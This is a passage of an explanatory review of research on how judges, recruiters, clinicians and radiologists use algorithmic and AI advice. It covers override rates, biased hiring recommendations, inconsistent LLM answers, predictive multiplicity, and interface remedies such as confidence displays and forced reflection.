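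Lawson and colleagues (2024) reviewed 21 articles and found little evidence that risk tools affected racial or ethnic groups differently, but they also found few high-quality studies. The review gives no strong reason to expect the tools to increase racial disparities in general, though they may still do so in particular courts, as the research on Kentucky suggests.

### Which judges override well

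Averages across a court can combine good and bad overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, using 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. The judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's release recommendations and 54% of its detention recommendations, or 18% overall.

A judge might override the algorithm because they want to release more or fewer people, which isn't a mistake in prediction. So the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they estimated how many would have missed court or been arrested again if the court had instead released the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest. They didn't know how detained defendants would have behaved, but the court had assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so they could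 estimate this from the results of judges who released nearly everyone.

About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points. An estimated 69% did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random.

The overall figures show how this is possible. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if the judges had released everyone. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct if released. This estimate is very uncertain because a small error in the 14.7% would change it a lot, but it suggests that the judges were detaining many of the wrong people.

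The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and for defendants with similar records. To find out why they did better, Angelova and colleagues trained a model to imitate each group's decisions using only the data available to the algorithm. Both imitations performed about equally well. The better judges outperformed their imitation and the others underperformed theirs, so the difference had to come from information the algorithm didn't have. The better judges seem to have picked out useful facts, while the others seem to have reacted to noise.

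The judges' files contained examples of both. The weaker judges were more likely than the better ones to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people whose files listed aggravating factors, such as a threat to a victim, even though these factors did predict misconduct. They set money bail about 10 percentage points more often, although the algorithm gave them no information about what defendants could afford. The better judges more often required supervision or treatment for drug or alcohol problems.

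Angelova and colleagues found that the weaker judges also released fewer unrelated defendants after hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. These judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and 5.4 points for defendants overall. One such case could therefore create a temporary racial disparity even though the algorithm's advice had not changed.

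In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance than the better judges to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and financial resources. Experience, political affiliation and legal training did not reliably distinguish the two groups. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges.

Accuracy and racial fairness tended to go together among the judges, although a trade-off was possible. About a third of the judges had smaller racial gaps in release rates than the algorithm would have had among defendants equally likely to commit misconduct. More accurate judges were more likely to be in this group.

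Angelova and colleagues call their evidence on the judges' behaviour suggestive. Their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the best 10% with confidence, so the "better" group consists of judges who were reasonably likely to outperform the algorithm.

The results also appear to conflict with those from Dane County, where the judge seemed to do better than the tool. This may be because the two studies made different comparisons. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's actual recommendations, which were stricter than the judge's decisions. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did. A tool can rank defendants well by risk and still recommend too much bail if its cut-off is too low.

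The judges also had different information. In the mid-Atlantic city, they usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which took place by video and lasted less than five minutes. Prosecutors almost never attended, and public defenders said little. The Dane County judge had a police affidavit and could hear from both lawyers, and so had more opportunity to learn something useful.

### When accepting the advice creates the disparity

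In the court studies, disparities arose mostly when judges rejected advice. If the advice favours one group, people can also create a disparity by accepting it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this by having 528 people in the United States choose job applicants to interview.

For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates. Four candidates were qualified. Two of them were white, and the other two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, so anyone paying attention had to choose two candidates of one race and one of the other. Another group of people had rated the four qualified candidates' work histories as about equally good, so participants had no obvious reason to favour either race.

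Participants first chose without AI and then saw recommendations from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers had written the recommendations and set the amount of bias. For the moderate bias, they used rates from tests of three real language models, and also reversed those rates to favour non-white candidates. The table shows the results for well-paid jobs, such as sales engineer or nurse practitioner.

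| Recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Estimated chance that participants chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Always favour white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately favour non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Always favour non-white candidates | 0% | 9% |

When the system's bias was moderate, participants reproduced its preferences almost exactly. They resisted a little when the bias was extreme, but still followed the recommendations about nine times out of ten. The results for poorly paid jobs were similar. The recommendations influenced even people who later called them poor. When the system always favoured non-white candidates for well-paid jobs, these participants were about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates than when they had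 no AI.

No single choice was a mistake, so not all of this is overreliance. When candidates are equally good, following a recommendation is a reasonable way to break a tie, and the employer is no worse off. But if thousands of recruiters break ties with the same biased system, one group will get far fewer interviews. A recruiter would have trouble noticing this from a few vacancies, and each participant saw only three sets of recommendations.

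Other features of the experiment also made participants more likely to defer to the AI. They were online workers with little time and no responsibility for the people they chose. In real hiring, candidates usually differ in ability, which gives recruiters better reasons to disagree with the advice. The 90% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often employers follow biased advice, but the experiment does show that bias can remain when a person makes the final choice.

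An AI system's age may affect which applicants it favours. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 language models on pairs of résumés for 24,024 postings per model and found that the direction of racial bias reversed between model generations. An employer who checks one model for bias and then upgrades could end up with the opposite bias. Screening software already carries legal risk. Gao and colleagues report that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, a large supplier of such software, must face claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers.

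### Why judges override and chatbot users defer

Judges in the mid-Atlantic city rejected more than half of the algorithm's detention recommendations, while people solving puzzles with a chatbot accepted 80% of the wrong answers they consulted. These rates differ partly because the studies measured different things. The chatbot experiments deliberately supplied wrong answers, whereas the court studies counted every departure from the advice, whether or not the advice was right. The same judges followed 82% of all recommendations, because most were for release and the judges usually agreed with those.

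A puzzle also has one correct answer, so someone who thinks the chatbot is probably right has no reason to answer differently. But a judge can accept a tool's estimate of a 20% risk and still think that 20% is low enough for release.

Judges have also usually made the same kind of decision hundreds of times, and they see facts that the tool doesn't. A study participant who can't remember a detail from a film, or who has four minutes to assess four equally good résumés, has little basis for disagreeing with the tool. Professionals with more information do override hiring software. Angelova and colleagues cite Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), who found that managers who often overrode hiring recommendations ended up with worse employees.

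The form of the advice probably matters too, since someone still has to turn a risk score into a decision, while a chatbot's answer can be used as it is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe an experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing algorithmic risk advice. Those participants weren't judges either, so judicial experience can't fully explain resistance to risk tools. Some may have kept their predictions because they already agreed with the advice.

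Courts can also make a tool easy to ignore. Pruss interviewed 23 people in Pennsylvania's criminal justice system, including 15 judges, about a sentencing tool the state introduced in 2020. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it, and some called it "useless" or "a waste of time". After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had reduced what judges saw to a small box. For low-risk and high-risk defendants, the box showed only "Additional Information", which was meant to prompt the judge to order a background report. Counties already had their own habits about when to order these reports, and the commission had not explained the tool well to judges.

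Pruss rejects distrust of algorithms as the main explanation, because even judges who supported risk assessment in general criticised this tool. Only 17% of the judges Pruss approached agreed to an interview, and they probably knew more about risk tools than most judges. If so, the typical judge may have paid the tool even less attention.

A tool's influence may also weaken over time. Stevenson and Doleac found that the Virginia tool affected sentences less as the years passed. Most chatbot experiments last a single session, which is too short to show whether people become more sceptical or more dependent.

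These explanations are hard to separate because the court studies and the chatbot experiments differ in so many ways. Therefore, if a court replaced a risk score with a chatbot's written recommendation, it couldn't assume that its judges would keep overriding the advice as often.

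## Why like cases get different decisions

Two defendants with identical records can get the same risk score and different decisions, because some judges follow the score more closely than others. The AI's advice can also vary, as when GPT-4o gave opposite advice to two people with similar symptoms. Inconsistency is a separate problem from inaccuracy, since a court that detained everyone would be consistent but often wrong. Even a court that is usually right may decide borderline cases by luck.

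A simple measure of inconsistency is the chance that two decisions on the same case differ. If a share s of the decisions on a case are "yes", that chance is

2s(1−s).

The chance that two randomly chosen decisions on like cases differ is 50% when the decisions are evenly split and 18% when 90% of them agree. This inconsistency can have four sources, and each needs its own test.

| What varies while the case stays the same | How to measure the effect |
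|---|---|
| The person who uses the advice | Give many people the same AI and compare their results with and without it |
| The run or the wording | Ask an LLM the same question several times, then in different words |
| The choice among equally accurate models | Count the cases on which the models disagree |
| The cut-off or the model version | Run old cases through both settings and count the changed decisions |

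### People who use the same advice differently

*Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (Yu, Moehring et al., 2024) measured how much the effect of one AI varied among 140 radiologists, who read chest X-rays with and without its predictions for 15 findings. Error was the difference between the probability a radiologist gave a finding and the reference probability, on a scale from 0 to 100.

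The AI raised the average error by 1.3 points for the radiologist it hurt most and lowered it by 1.4 points for the one it helped most. On the broader question of whether an X-ray was abnormal at all, the effects ranged from 8.9 points worse to 5.6 points better. Some of this spread is due to chance, because each radiologist read only 60 patients' X-rays. After a correction for chance, the half who benefited more improved by 0.47 points on average, and the other half got worse by 0.36 points.

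Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict which radiologists would benefit from AI. Yu and colleagues also found no reliable link between skill and benefit when they measured skill on one set of cases and benefit on another. Measuring both on the same cases made weaker radiologists seem to gain more, because someone who does badly partly through bad luck will tend to do better next time, with or without AI.

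Radiologists who were more accurate without the AI were generally still more accurate with it, so using the same tool did not make them equally accurate. The size of the AI's errors had a clearer effect. Predictions within 20 points of the reference reduced radiologists' error by 0.7 points on average, while predictions more than 80 points off were rare but raised it by 16.8.

These figures measure accuracy, not how often two radiologists would reach opposite diagnoses for the same patient. A change of one point would rarely alter a diagnosis by itself.

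### Repeated questions

An LLM usually chooses each next piece of text partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Developers can remove most of this randomness, but some remains. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) put 500 questions to three models 20 times each, with settings meant to make the answers identical. Each question described a court case on which the judges had split and asked which of two parties should win. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%.

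A question counted as having a conflict if even one of its 20 answers differed from the rest. With one dissent, two answers picked at random would differ only about 10% of the time. The cases were also hard enough to divide judges, and the models are old. Still, the paper points out that judges who decide a case by tossing a coin commit serious misconduct. Someone who loses because of a model's random answer has a similar complaint to someone whose judge did that.

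*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 recent models on questions most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original question and three close variants, which may differ in a name or the layout of a picture. Each model answered every question six times.

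The usual score is the share of individual answers that are right. The strict score is the chance that a model answers all four questions in a family correctly four times each. Suppose a model answers one question correctly five times out of six. Its usual score on that question is 83%, but only 5 of the 15 ways to choose four of those six answers leave out the wrong one, so its chance of giving four right answers is 33%.

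The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and averaged 86% on the strict measure. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, the strict score would be only 61%, so the mistakes must have clustered on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong every time, and the other half came from questions that it got right on some tries and wrong on others.

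Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had trouble with during development, so the scores don't show how often models fail on ordinary questions. People without tools answered 91% of the original questions correctly. The researchers didn't test whether the same person would be right every time.

### Reworded cases

Patients with the same illness describe it in different words. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sense and Sensitivity*, tested whether this affects medical advice. They rewrote patients' cases in a more colourful or anxious tone, or changed or removed the patient's gender after excluding cases where gender mattered. Five LLMs and ten physicians decided whether each patient could manage at home, whether they needed an appointment, and whether they needed a test or referral. The majority view of three physicians on the original version counted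 as the right answer.

GPT-4o got 91.7% of the original decisions right, slightly more than the physicians' 90.5%. Its accuracy fell by 10.1 percentage points when the cases were rewritten in a more colourful tone. A rewrite might change the medical meaning, so the researchers also measured accuracy on only the cases where the physicians' majority view had stayed the same. GPT-4o's accuracy still fell by an average of 3.6 points across the four kinds of rewrite, and DeepSeek-R1-32B's fell by 14.2. The physicians' accuracy hardly changed, but this is not a fair comparison with the models because the researchers had selected these cases for the stability of the physicians' views.

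A change in accuracy can also understate how many answers changed. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested four AI systems that answer questions about images of diseased tissue. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy, yet it changed 8% to 23% of the answers. If rewording the question for 100 patients makes eight right answers wrong and eight wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same, but 16 patients get a different answer.

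Better models may be less sensitive to wording. In *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026), strong models mostly gave the same answer to four versions of the same request, while weaker ones often changed their answers. But a model that answers consistently when a question is repeated can still be inconsistent when the question is reworded. According to *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026), a model used to judge answers can become more consistent in one of these ways and less consistent in the other.

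Hiring raises the same problem, because applicants with equal qualifications write different résumés. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations. They presented the same facts about each candidate as bullet points, as prose, with extra words, with AI-polished phrasing, and with the kind of damage file conversion causes. Six small open models scored every résumé separately. The researchers then compared pairs of candidates to see which had the higher score.

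Changing the presentation altered the results of 28.5% to 45.6% of these comparisons, depending on the model. Not every change would have meant rejecting a better candidate, because about a fifth of the pairs were equally qualified and a move from a tie to a preference counted as a change. Only 4% of a keyword-matching program's results changed, partly because the rewrites kept many of the keywords. But an employer who chose that program for its stability alone would have lost accuracy, since it gave the stronger candidate the higher score in 49% of pairs, counting ties as failures, compared with 78% for the best LLM.

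Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) found in *Can AI Judge You?* that when an LLM compares two résumés side by side, their order affects which one it picks. Scoring each résumé separately avoids this problem.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

A bank may have to choose between several models that predict loan defaults equally well. These models can still give different predictions for the same applicant, which researchers call predictive multiplicity.

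Suppose two models each get 80 out of 100 yes-or-no cases right. They disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong. If e is each model's error rate and o is the share of cases that both get wrong, then

share of cases on which they disagree = 2(e − o).

If two models are each wrong in 20% of cases, they never disagree when they make exactly the same mistakes. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong in 4% of cases and they disagree in 32%. If they never make the same mistake, they disagree in 40%. The decision for those 40 people out of 100 depends entirely on which model the bank picked, and the bank can't choose between the models on accuracy because they are equally accurate.

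*Accounting for Model Uncertainty in Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021) describes two measures of how much predictions depend on the choice of model. Discrepancy is the largest share of people whose prediction would change if a single competing model replaced the chosen one. Ambiguity is the share whose prediction would change under at least one of the competing models. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) found a discrepancy of 17% and an ambiguity of 44% using rearrest records.

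Conflicting predictions can also affect one group more than another. In data on violent reoffending, the same paper found that models with nearly equal accuracy gave conflicting predictions for 72.9% of African-American defendants and 37.2% of white defendants. A court that compared only the models' overall accuracy would not see this difference.

The random numbers used to start a model's training can affect a diagnosis. In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 50 copies of each of 20 medical image classifiers. The copies differed only in the random starting values of their final layer. Only two of the 1,000 models were statistically distinguishable from the most accurate copy in their group. But at least two copies gave different answers on 1.2% of blood-cell images with one design and on 50% of breast ultrasounds with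 another.

The 50% figure counts every ultrasound on which at least one of the 50 copies differed from the rest, so any two copies may have disagreed on far fewer than half. When only one copy differed, two copies chosen at random would disagree only about 4% of the time. Some models may also have been worse in ways the tests couldn't detect, since accuracy on breast ultrasounds varied by up to 16 points among copies of one design.

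*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes research finding that models tend to disagree most about cases near the line between yes and no. A bank could argue that either decision is defensible for a borderline applicant, but the applicant would have reason to question a refusal if an equally accurate model would have approved the loan.

### Cut-offs and updates

A risk tool produces a probability, and someone has to decide what counts as high risk. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi treat this choice as a question of values, not of evidence. Suppose a court considers a missed hearing R times as bad as a needless detention. Detention then makes sense if the risk of a missed hearing is above

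1/(1+R).

A court that sets R at 2 should detain defendants whose risk is above 33%, while one that sets R at 3 should detain those above 25%. If a defendant has a 30% risk, the first court releases them and the second detains them, even though both courts apply their own standards consistently and get the same score from the tool.

An update to the AI system can have the same effect as lowering the cut-off. If a new version raises every score by 3 percentage points, people who would have scored just over 30% before will now exceed a 33% cut-off. Updates rarely shift all scores equally, though, so average results may show little about who is affected.

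Lockfisch and colleagues replaced 50 copies of a small neural network with 50 copies of a larger one of the same type. On chest X-rays, average accuracy barely changed, from 83.0% to 82.8%, but for 5.2% of the images the copies went from all agreeing to disagreeing, or the reverse. On breast ultrasounds, accuracy rose from 84.7% to 89.1%, and agreement changed in the same way for 30.8% of the images. Some images that every copy of the smaller network had classified correctly got conflicting answers from copies of the larger one.

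LLM updates can be just as disruptive, even when they are improvements. In Kelly and colleagues' test, Claude Fable 5.1 had a strict score of 49.7%, and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. Settings also matter. Gemini 4 Carbon's strict score fell from 80.5% to 63.1% when the researchers reduced how much it reasoned before answering. Users may not choose when a model changes. After Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash, requests for it went to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

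### Whether AI makes decisions more consistent

People are inconsistent too. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan writes that different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, and that a single judge's treatment varies from day to day. A fixed formula always gives the same score to the same recorded data, so it could remove some of this variation.

The best-known evidence for this argument comes from Kleinberg and colleagues, who compared bail decisions in New York City with a machine-learning model's predictions. The extra defendants jailed by stricter judges came from across the whole range of predicted risk. If judges ranked defendants by risk in the same way and differed only in strictness, those extra defendants would have been the riskiest of the ones a lenient judge would release. Whether a low-risk defendant went to jail could therefore depend on which judge heard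 the case.

Judges also seem to have given too much weight to the current charge. They tended to release high-risk people who faced minor charges and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a model trained to imitate the judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did. Such a model copies the judges' general habits but not their unpredictable variation between cases, so much of that variation was probably noise.

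Kleinberg and colleagues then simulated release decisions based on predicted risk. Crime fell by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or the jailing rate fell by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. A court could not have both results at once. Racial disparities also fell in the simulations.

These figures depend on several assumptions:

- "Crime" here mostly means failing to appear in court. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a digest of the study, describes this as the only legal basis for pretrial release decisions in the city's non-felony cases. A judge who also cared about other outcomes might reasonably have ranked defendants differently. The researchers checked for some other concerns, and found that violent crime would fall too.
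- The simulation allows only release or detention. Real judges could set bail, and the amount affects who goes home.
- The researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved from the results of more lenient judges, which works only if lenient and strict judges received similar cases. For people whom even the most lenient judges jailed, they tried a range of assumptions about what the judges had seen.
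- The rule makes every decision. If judges could override it, as they usually can, some of their inconsistency would return.

A later analysis of the same data supports a narrower use of the model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe work by Rambachan (2024), who estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing the judges' decisions where they made such mistakes gave better results than leaving every decision to them. Whether replacing all of their decisions would be better depended on how one weighed crime against detention.

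A formula is also consistent only with respect to the facts it receives. When a child-welfare worker treats two families with the same score differently because of what callers reported, the worker may be making good use of information that the score leaves out. An LLM may be less consistent than a formula, since it can give different answers when given the same file twice.

### When everyone uses the same system

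Consistent decisions can make errors harder to escape. Suppose 1,000 qualified people each apply to five employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. The table compares employers whose mistakes are independent with employers who share a system that wrongly rejects the same people every time.

| Applicants wrongly rejected by | Independent mistakes | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| No employer | 328 | 800 |
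| One to four employers | 672 | 0 |
| All five employers | fewer than 1 | 200 |

Both situations produce about 1,000 wrongful rejections, and each employer is 80% accurate with these applicants, so a study of any one employer would find no difference. But with the shared system, 200 qualified people get no offers. Lockfisch and colleagues acknowledge that disagreement between models can be useful for this reason, though they consider it a serious risk in medicine.

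Real employers fall between the two columns. Human recruiters often share prejudices, so their mistakes aren't independent, and two employers with the same software may use different cut-offs or give it different job descriptions. One advantage of a shared error is that a single correction can reach everyone, as with Optum's algorithm.

Using several models gives less protection if they make the same mistakes. Lockfisch and colleagues found medical images that all 50 copies of a classifier got wrong in the same way, so comparing the copies would not have revealed the error. Kelly and colleagues found that failures overlapped even among models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. In question families that at least three models failed, the hardest question accounted for an average of 61% of the wrong or missing answers. The expected share would have been 43% if each model's failures had fallen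 on random questions within the family.

In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The researchers had chosen questions that models found difficult, so models may share fewer failures in ordinary use. But someone who checks one company's model against another's can't assume that matching answers are independent evidence.

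## What training, interface design and human review can correct

People may accept a wrong recommendation because they do not know that the system performs poorly on such cases, because they did not stop to think, or because they lack the fact that would have exposed the mistake. Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place.

| What goes wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|
| The person can't see why the AI gave its answer | Explanations |
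| The person doesn't know which kinds of case the AI gets wrong | Descriptions of known failures |
| The person doesn't know how far to trust this particular answer | Confidence displays |
| The person accepts the answer without thinking | Deciding first, or a forced delay |
| The person has false beliefs about AI in general | Training |
| The person never learns which decisions were mistakes | Outcome feedback |
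| The person combines the evidence badly even when well informed | Giving the whole case to the person or the AI |

Training, interface design and human review don't supply facts missing from the AI's data. Someone still has to find those facts, as a child-welfare worker does by listening to a caller.

A remedy can also raise accuracy without making anyone better at spotting the AI's mistakes. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and people accept 70% of its advice whether it is right or wrong. They get 62% of cases right. If a new interface leads them to accept 90% of the advice, they get 74% right, although they still can't tell good advice from bad. Schoeffer and colleagues therefore argue that experimenters should measure both accuracy and reliance when testing a remedy.

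### Explanations

An explanation shows why an AI gave an answer, for instance by highlighting the words that led it to call a hotel review fake. Explanations are meant to help people notice when the AI's reasons are bad, but a 2022 meta-analysis cited by Schoeffer and colleagues suggests that in most experiments they did not significantly improve accuracy.

Explanations can make wrong advice more persuasive. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites experiments in which people who saw explanations trusted incorrect recommendations more. In another experiment, explanations raised trust even though they were not based on how the algorithm worked.

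An explanation is more useful if it makes the answer easy to check. A chatbot that recommends a dose could show the guideline passage that gives the dose, so that a doctor can compare the two. Microsoft (2024) reviewed about 50 papers on overreliance on generative AI and reported that explanations designed for checking reduced overreliance. It reported the same effect for first-person expressions of uncertainty, such as "I'm not sure", and for an AI's criticism of its own answer.

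### Descriptions of where a system fails

Developers can tell people which kinds of cases the system tends to get wrong, instead of explaining each answer. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people on three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, classifying satellite images and identifying birds. The hotel and bird results in the discussion of synergy come from this experiment.

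For each task, 25 people worked alone, 25 saw an AI's answers, and 25 saw the answers plus occasional warnings. Each person judged 30 cases. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on 95% of the 20 ordinary cases, 40% of five cases of one difficult kind, and 20% of five cases of another. The warnings appeared on the ten difficult cases and gave the AI's record on that kind of case. The researchers kept them short and rare because earlier work had found that people who saw more detail about a model became worse at noticing its errors.

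People with warnings were about 14 percentage points more accurate than people working alone on the reviews, and about 8 points more accurate on the birds. There was no clear difference on the satellite images, perhaps because people already got around 90% right by themselves. The warnings did not produce a significant overall gain over the AI's answers alone in any of the tasks, so the warnings' own contribution is uncertain.

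The warnings did help people identify two similar woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, but people who also saw the warnings did not. But the warnings didn't improve people's results on the flagged hotel reviews. People could read that the AI was right about only 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Always giving the opposite answer would have scored 80% on those reviews, but a warning like this only helps people who work out how to use it.

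Most of the gain on the reviews came from cases without a warning, because people followed the AI more often there. That was sensible in this experiment, where the AI was nearly always right on those cases. In a hospital, staff might take the absence of a warning to mean that the AI was reliable, even on cases where it had a weakness the developers hadn't found.

A warning also tells people which cases the AI is likely to get wrong, which removing its humanlike name and logo can't do.

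### Showing how sure the AI is

A general accuracy figure doesn't help anyone decide which of an AI's answers to doubt. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared several kinds of information in an experiment with 272 people, who judged whether each of 40 Californians earned more than $80,000 a year. The AI judged 32 of the 40 correctly.

| What participants saw | Average share right |
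|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| The AI's answer | 79.0% |
| The answer, after learning that the AI is 80% accurate | 79.6% |
| The answer and the AI's confidence in it | 82.5% |
| The answer and the AI's accuracy on similar people | 81.5% |

Only the last two groups did significantly better than people without AI. Those who saw the AI's confidence got 33 out of 40 right, one more than the AI alone. If the difference isn't due to chance, this is a small case of synergy.

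The researchers chose the AI's eight mistakes so that half came with low confidence and half with high confidence. People who saw either kind of case-specific figure alongside the answers accepted fewer of the low-confidence mistakes and more of the high-confidence ones than people who saw only the answers. Showing these figures could therefore do harm if a model's wrong answers usually come with high confidence.

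Physicians using a chatbot often have no reliable confidence figure for its answers. The 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, by Qazi and colleagues, tested ratings supplied by other models. It randomly divided 72 physicians, all with training in AI, into two groups. Both groups worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical accuracy rating with a traffic-light color from green to red. Each rating was an average from three LLMs of different families.

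Physicians with the extra information scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is the most direct evidence that a change to the screen can help trained doctors who use a modern chatbot, though the interval includes very small effects. If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it would be about 15 points on each of them. The overall score doesn't show whether some physicians also became more reluctant to accept sound advice. If they did, the gain on the flawed cases would have to be larger still. The trial also can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light.

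The planted errors may have made the traffic light look better than it would in a clinic. Three other models can probably recognise a mistake that a researcher inserted, because none of them would have made it. But leading models' failures overlap, so the others are more likely to share a mistake that ChatGPT makes by itself, and the light could then be green for the answers that most need checking.

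### Making people think before they accept

Some people have the information they need but don't use it, so researchers have tried designs that make people stop and think, called cognitive forcing functions. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues tested three of them with 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. One design made people decide before they saw the AI's suggestion, then let them change their minds. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third made them click a button to see it. For comparison, other screens showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, sometimes with a confidence figure, or offered no AI help.

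The simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of meals. The figures for meals where it was right are approximate because they are calculated from the other averages.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Forced reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
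| Accepted the AI's wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced reflection clearly reduced overreliance, but when the AI was wrong, people still did much worse than those who had never seen its suggestions. Total accuracy hardly changed. In the joint-accuracy formula, p·a + (1−p)(1−b), forced reflection lowered b, the share of wrong advice that people accept, and seems also to have lowered a, the share of right advice that they accept. The formula is only a rough guide here because a meal has many ingredients, and someone who rejects the AI's wrong ingredient may still pick another wrong one.

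Lowering a does more harm as the AI improves. In this experiment, forced reflection gained 19 points on meals where the AI was wrong and lost about 5 on meals where it was right. If people behaved the same way with a better AI, the losses would outweigh the gains once it was right more than about 79% of the time. That threshold is only illustrative, since the 5-point loss may be partly chance. Still, a hospital with a very accurate system has good reason to check for such losses before adding a delay to every case.

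People also disliked being slowed down. When the AI was wrong, they performed best with the designs they trusted and liked least, so a company that chooses a design by user satisfaction may pick the one with which people miss the most errors. The benefit was clear only among people who said they enjoyed demanding mental work, whose acceptance of the wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest it fell from 50% to 37%, a difference that could be due to chance. Buçinca and colleagues suggest slowing people down only in the few cases where it is likely to improve the decision.

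Deciding before seeing the AI's advice suits people who would otherwise adopt a chatbot's answer without forming a view. It is poorly suited to the radiologists who already had a view and gave the AI too little weight. Schoeffer and colleagues note that people may anchor on their first guess, so committing to an answer could make those radiologists even more likely to dismiss good advice.

### Training and feedback

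Training can correct a false belief, such as the idea that a confident tone shows knowledge, but little evidence shows that it stops people from accepting wrong advice. Planted errors still lowered the scores of the trained physicians in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Green cites older research in which training reduced some aspects of automation bias, but the bias persisted even when people were explicitly told to check the system.

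Trusting a recommendation less may not be enough to stop people from accepting it. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports a pilot experiment, mostly with nurses. On average, participants trusted wrong recommendations less than right ones, but they still accepted half of the wrong ones. The researchers suggest that people may accept a wrong recommendation because it looks plausible, saves effort or is hard to verify. A course on automation bias can't make recommendations easier to verify.

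Radiologists in the mammogram experiment saw ten correct suggestions from the system before they saw any wrong ones. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, the correct suggestions served to establish the system's credibility. A vendor's demonstration on easy cases could have the same effect on new staff, so training on a particular system should include cases it gets wrong, preferably of the kinds staff will meet.

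Outcome feedback would let people keep learning after the course ends. The results from Shaw and Nave and from Berger and colleagues are encouraging, but neither isolates the effect of feedback. Behzad and colleagues' experiment can't isolate it either, because they told every participant after each decision whether it was right. Their confidence displays might work less well where nobody learns the outcome.

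A judge could learn the wrong lesson from incomplete feedback. Suppose a judge releases 80 defendants and detains 20. Of those released, 12 miss a hearing, and of those detained, 15 would have attended. The judge hears about the 12 mistaken releases but none of the 15 needless detentions. A judge who learned only from the visible mistakes would become stricter, although needless detention was the more common error. The court could instead show the judge how people with similar records behaved after more lenient colleagues released them.

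### Giving some cases wholly to the person or the AI

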